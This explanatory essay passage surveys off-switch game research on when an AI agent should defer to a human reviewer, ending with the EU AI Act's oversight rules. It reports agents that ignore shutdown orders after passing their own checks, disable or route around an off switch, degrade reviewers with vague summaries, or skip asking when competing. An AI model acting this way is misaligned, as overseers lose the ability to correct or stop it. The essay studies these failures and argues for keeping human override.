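These two mistakes are likely to occur together. Suppose the agent estimates h from how often the reviewer disagrees with it, each ticket has two possible decisions, and the agent's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. At their true error rates, they will disagree on 32% of tickets. An agent that is sure it is right 95% of the time can explain this only by concluding that the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. More tickets will make the agent more confident in the 30% figure without bringing its estimate closer to the true rate.

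The agent can also make the reviewer less reliable, even if it has no goal of gaining more freedom. It often writes the summary that the reviewer reads, and a vague summary leads to more mistakes, which the agent then treats as a reason to ask less often.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that if an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, a human veto can only hinder it, so the agent benefits from anything that makes a veto less likely. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are, and that the argument doesn't cover agents that are uncertain about their goals.

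Misjudging the reviewer matters much less when a wrong block only causes a delay, because the takeover threshold then barely changes unless the agent believes the specialist misses nearly all of the agent's mistakes. An agent that overrates itself is still dangerous under this kind of review, because if it believes its p is 0.999, it will act alone whatever it thinks of the specialist.

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the agent's model of the human is wrong. If the model left out something the human cared about, the agent disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. An agent whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more often than it needed to, but it still did better than the always-obedient agent.

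They also considered an agent with the wrong value of β. The error can change the decisions of an agent that averages over everything the human might want, but it doesn't affect one that picks the preferences that best explain the orders, because a wrong β rescales those preferences without changing which action is best. Such an agent can therefore learn from a reviewer without knowing exactly how reliable the reviewer is, at least if the reviewer's errors follow the assumed formula.

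Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to deal with a faulty model. The agent at first obeys every order (for ten rounds in the simulation) and checks whether its model can explain each order separately. If the model often fails, the agent keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

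Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the trial period relies on parts of the agent that may be faulty. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) For example, an agent might record a good action and a bad one as the same action. After watching the human choose the good one every time, it would conclude that it had predicted every order correctly, and then do the bad one forever. If the good action is shutting down, the agent would pass its own test and then ignore every shutdown order.

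Carey's main example is an agent with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it count a large loss as a gain. In half of the faulty cases, it takes an action that causes the human a loss of 50, whatever the human orders. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because the largest possible gain is 2. A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent has no incentive to.

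If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the button, the human can get an expected value of 0.9, from a gain of 1 when the agent works and zero when it is faulty. But the losses return if the agent can find a way around the button. Rewarding the agent heavily for shutting down doesn't work either, because it then shuts down even when nothing is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, built into an agent that has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

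In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) accept that faulty models are a real problem but reply that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. They examine three other assumptions in the original game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human carries no penalty. Relaxing any of them can make the agent stop deferring.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the human tells the agent to shut down after it proposes a harmful action. The agent can do better by skipping a turn and proposing something else than by shutting down. Letting the human also answer "wait" removes this reason to ignore the order, because "shut down" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. Reviewer errors are harder to deal with, because people find long plans difficult to judge. The agent can ask about one small step at a time, but this multiplies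 the number of reviews, and few people would want a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug.

Freedman and Gleave would accept an agent that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. They point out that such an agent can still shut down whenever someone tells it to. In the off-switch game, acting alone means bypassing the human altogether, perhaps by disabling the switch. A support agent that issues a refund without asking has not bypassed its supervisor in this way if the supervisor can still halt it. An organisation can therefore let its agent decide when to ask without letting it decide whether to obey an order to stop.

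### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

Even a rational reviewer may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The code works with either an old or a new version of the operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

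| Computer | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should say no on the old version, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on the new one, where it is worth 2. The expected value is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code. The agent should therefore sometimes act alone even though the user never reasons badly.

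But if the agent can tell the user which version the code is for, the user can decide all four cases correctly, and the expected value rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make the decision. When communication is limited, giving the human more information can reduce how often the agent should ask, so an organisation can't assume that a better-informed reviewer will lead an agent to escalate more. If an agent keeps concluding that its reviewer is unhelpful, the first thing to check is whether it has told the reviewer what it knows.

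An agent can also judge its overseer correctly and still cause harm. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a failing shelf bracket. Grabbing an item from that shelf would be worth −840 on average, because the stack will probably fall. The supervisor can't see the problem. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and values a safe grab at 430, so the grab is worth 49 to her and she would approve it. Asking her would lower the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that she would say yes, decides that asking isn't worthwhile, and grabs the item.

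Tong's solution is for both sides to treat the robot's question as a warning. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the supervisor should stop it whenever it asks. The robot in this model cannot stop by itself, which makes the failure look worse than it would in the off-switch game. But the same failure can happen on a support desk if escalated tickets look like routine ones.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, so its willingness to ask depends on what its training rewarded. The off-switch game is a special case in which the human always checks when asked. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for deferring. An agent that already knows the right answer then does better by not asking, even if the human is rational.

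Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, examine whether agents that accept oversight individually still accept it when several of them interact. Two competing agents might not if each expects the other to act without asking a person, because an agent that waited for an answer would fall behind.

### Who should set the threshold?

The agent has the best view of the individual case. It may notice that a message is in a language the reviewer can't read, or that the reviewer has just approved 40 tickets in two minutes. But it interprets these facts with the same model that produced its proposal, so it has difficulty noticing when that model is wrong.

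The operator (the organisation that runs the agent) can measure both error rates with seeded tests and audits that don't rely on the agent's opinion, and can correct the agent's stated p before applying the rule. Making the agent more doubtful is a poor substitute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

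The operator's weakness is that it pays for the reviews but may not bear all of the harm. Suppose a mistake on a takeover ticket costs £2,000, of which the customer bears £1,960. With a perfect reviewer, a threshold of 0.9 minimises the operator's own costs, but minimising everyone's costs requires a threshold of 0.998. At a p of 0.97, acting alone costs the operator £1.20 and its customers £58.80 on average.

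An outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer, can make the operator take those losses into account. It can require a minimum threshold for certain actions, or demand evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. But it knows less about individual cases than the operator does, and its rules change slowly. A regulator that set one threshold for every decision would repeat the mistake of the 90% cutoff on a larger scale.

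The most defensible arrangement is for outside rules to set minimum requirements, the operator to set the costs and measure the error rates, and the agent to supply p for each case. The agent can also report doubts about the reviewer, but these should only lead to more caution, such as holding the case or sending it to someone else. This restriction loses some value whenever the agent is right that a review is pointless, but the loss is usually small if a wrong block merely delays the case. For example, if the specialist blocks 5% of right proposals and each freeze costs £40, the loss on a takeover ticket where the agent's proposal is right averages about £6, which is £4 for the review and £2 for needless freezes. The loss can be much larger if the reviewer's decision takes effect immediately and nobody can undo it. For those decisions, the operator should use measured error rates to decide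 whether to have a reviewer at all.

The toddler example is compatible with this division. Somebody has to prevent a small child from stopping a car on a motorway, but the manufacturer can do this in advance by giving the off switch to an adult who monitors the car remotely, so the car never needs to assess its passenger's judgement.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whatever the expected costs. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An agent that handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

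Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

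These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a lender could still let its agent act alone above a threshold. But the lender can't use a reviewer's high error rate to justify removing people's ability to overrule the agent or shut it down.
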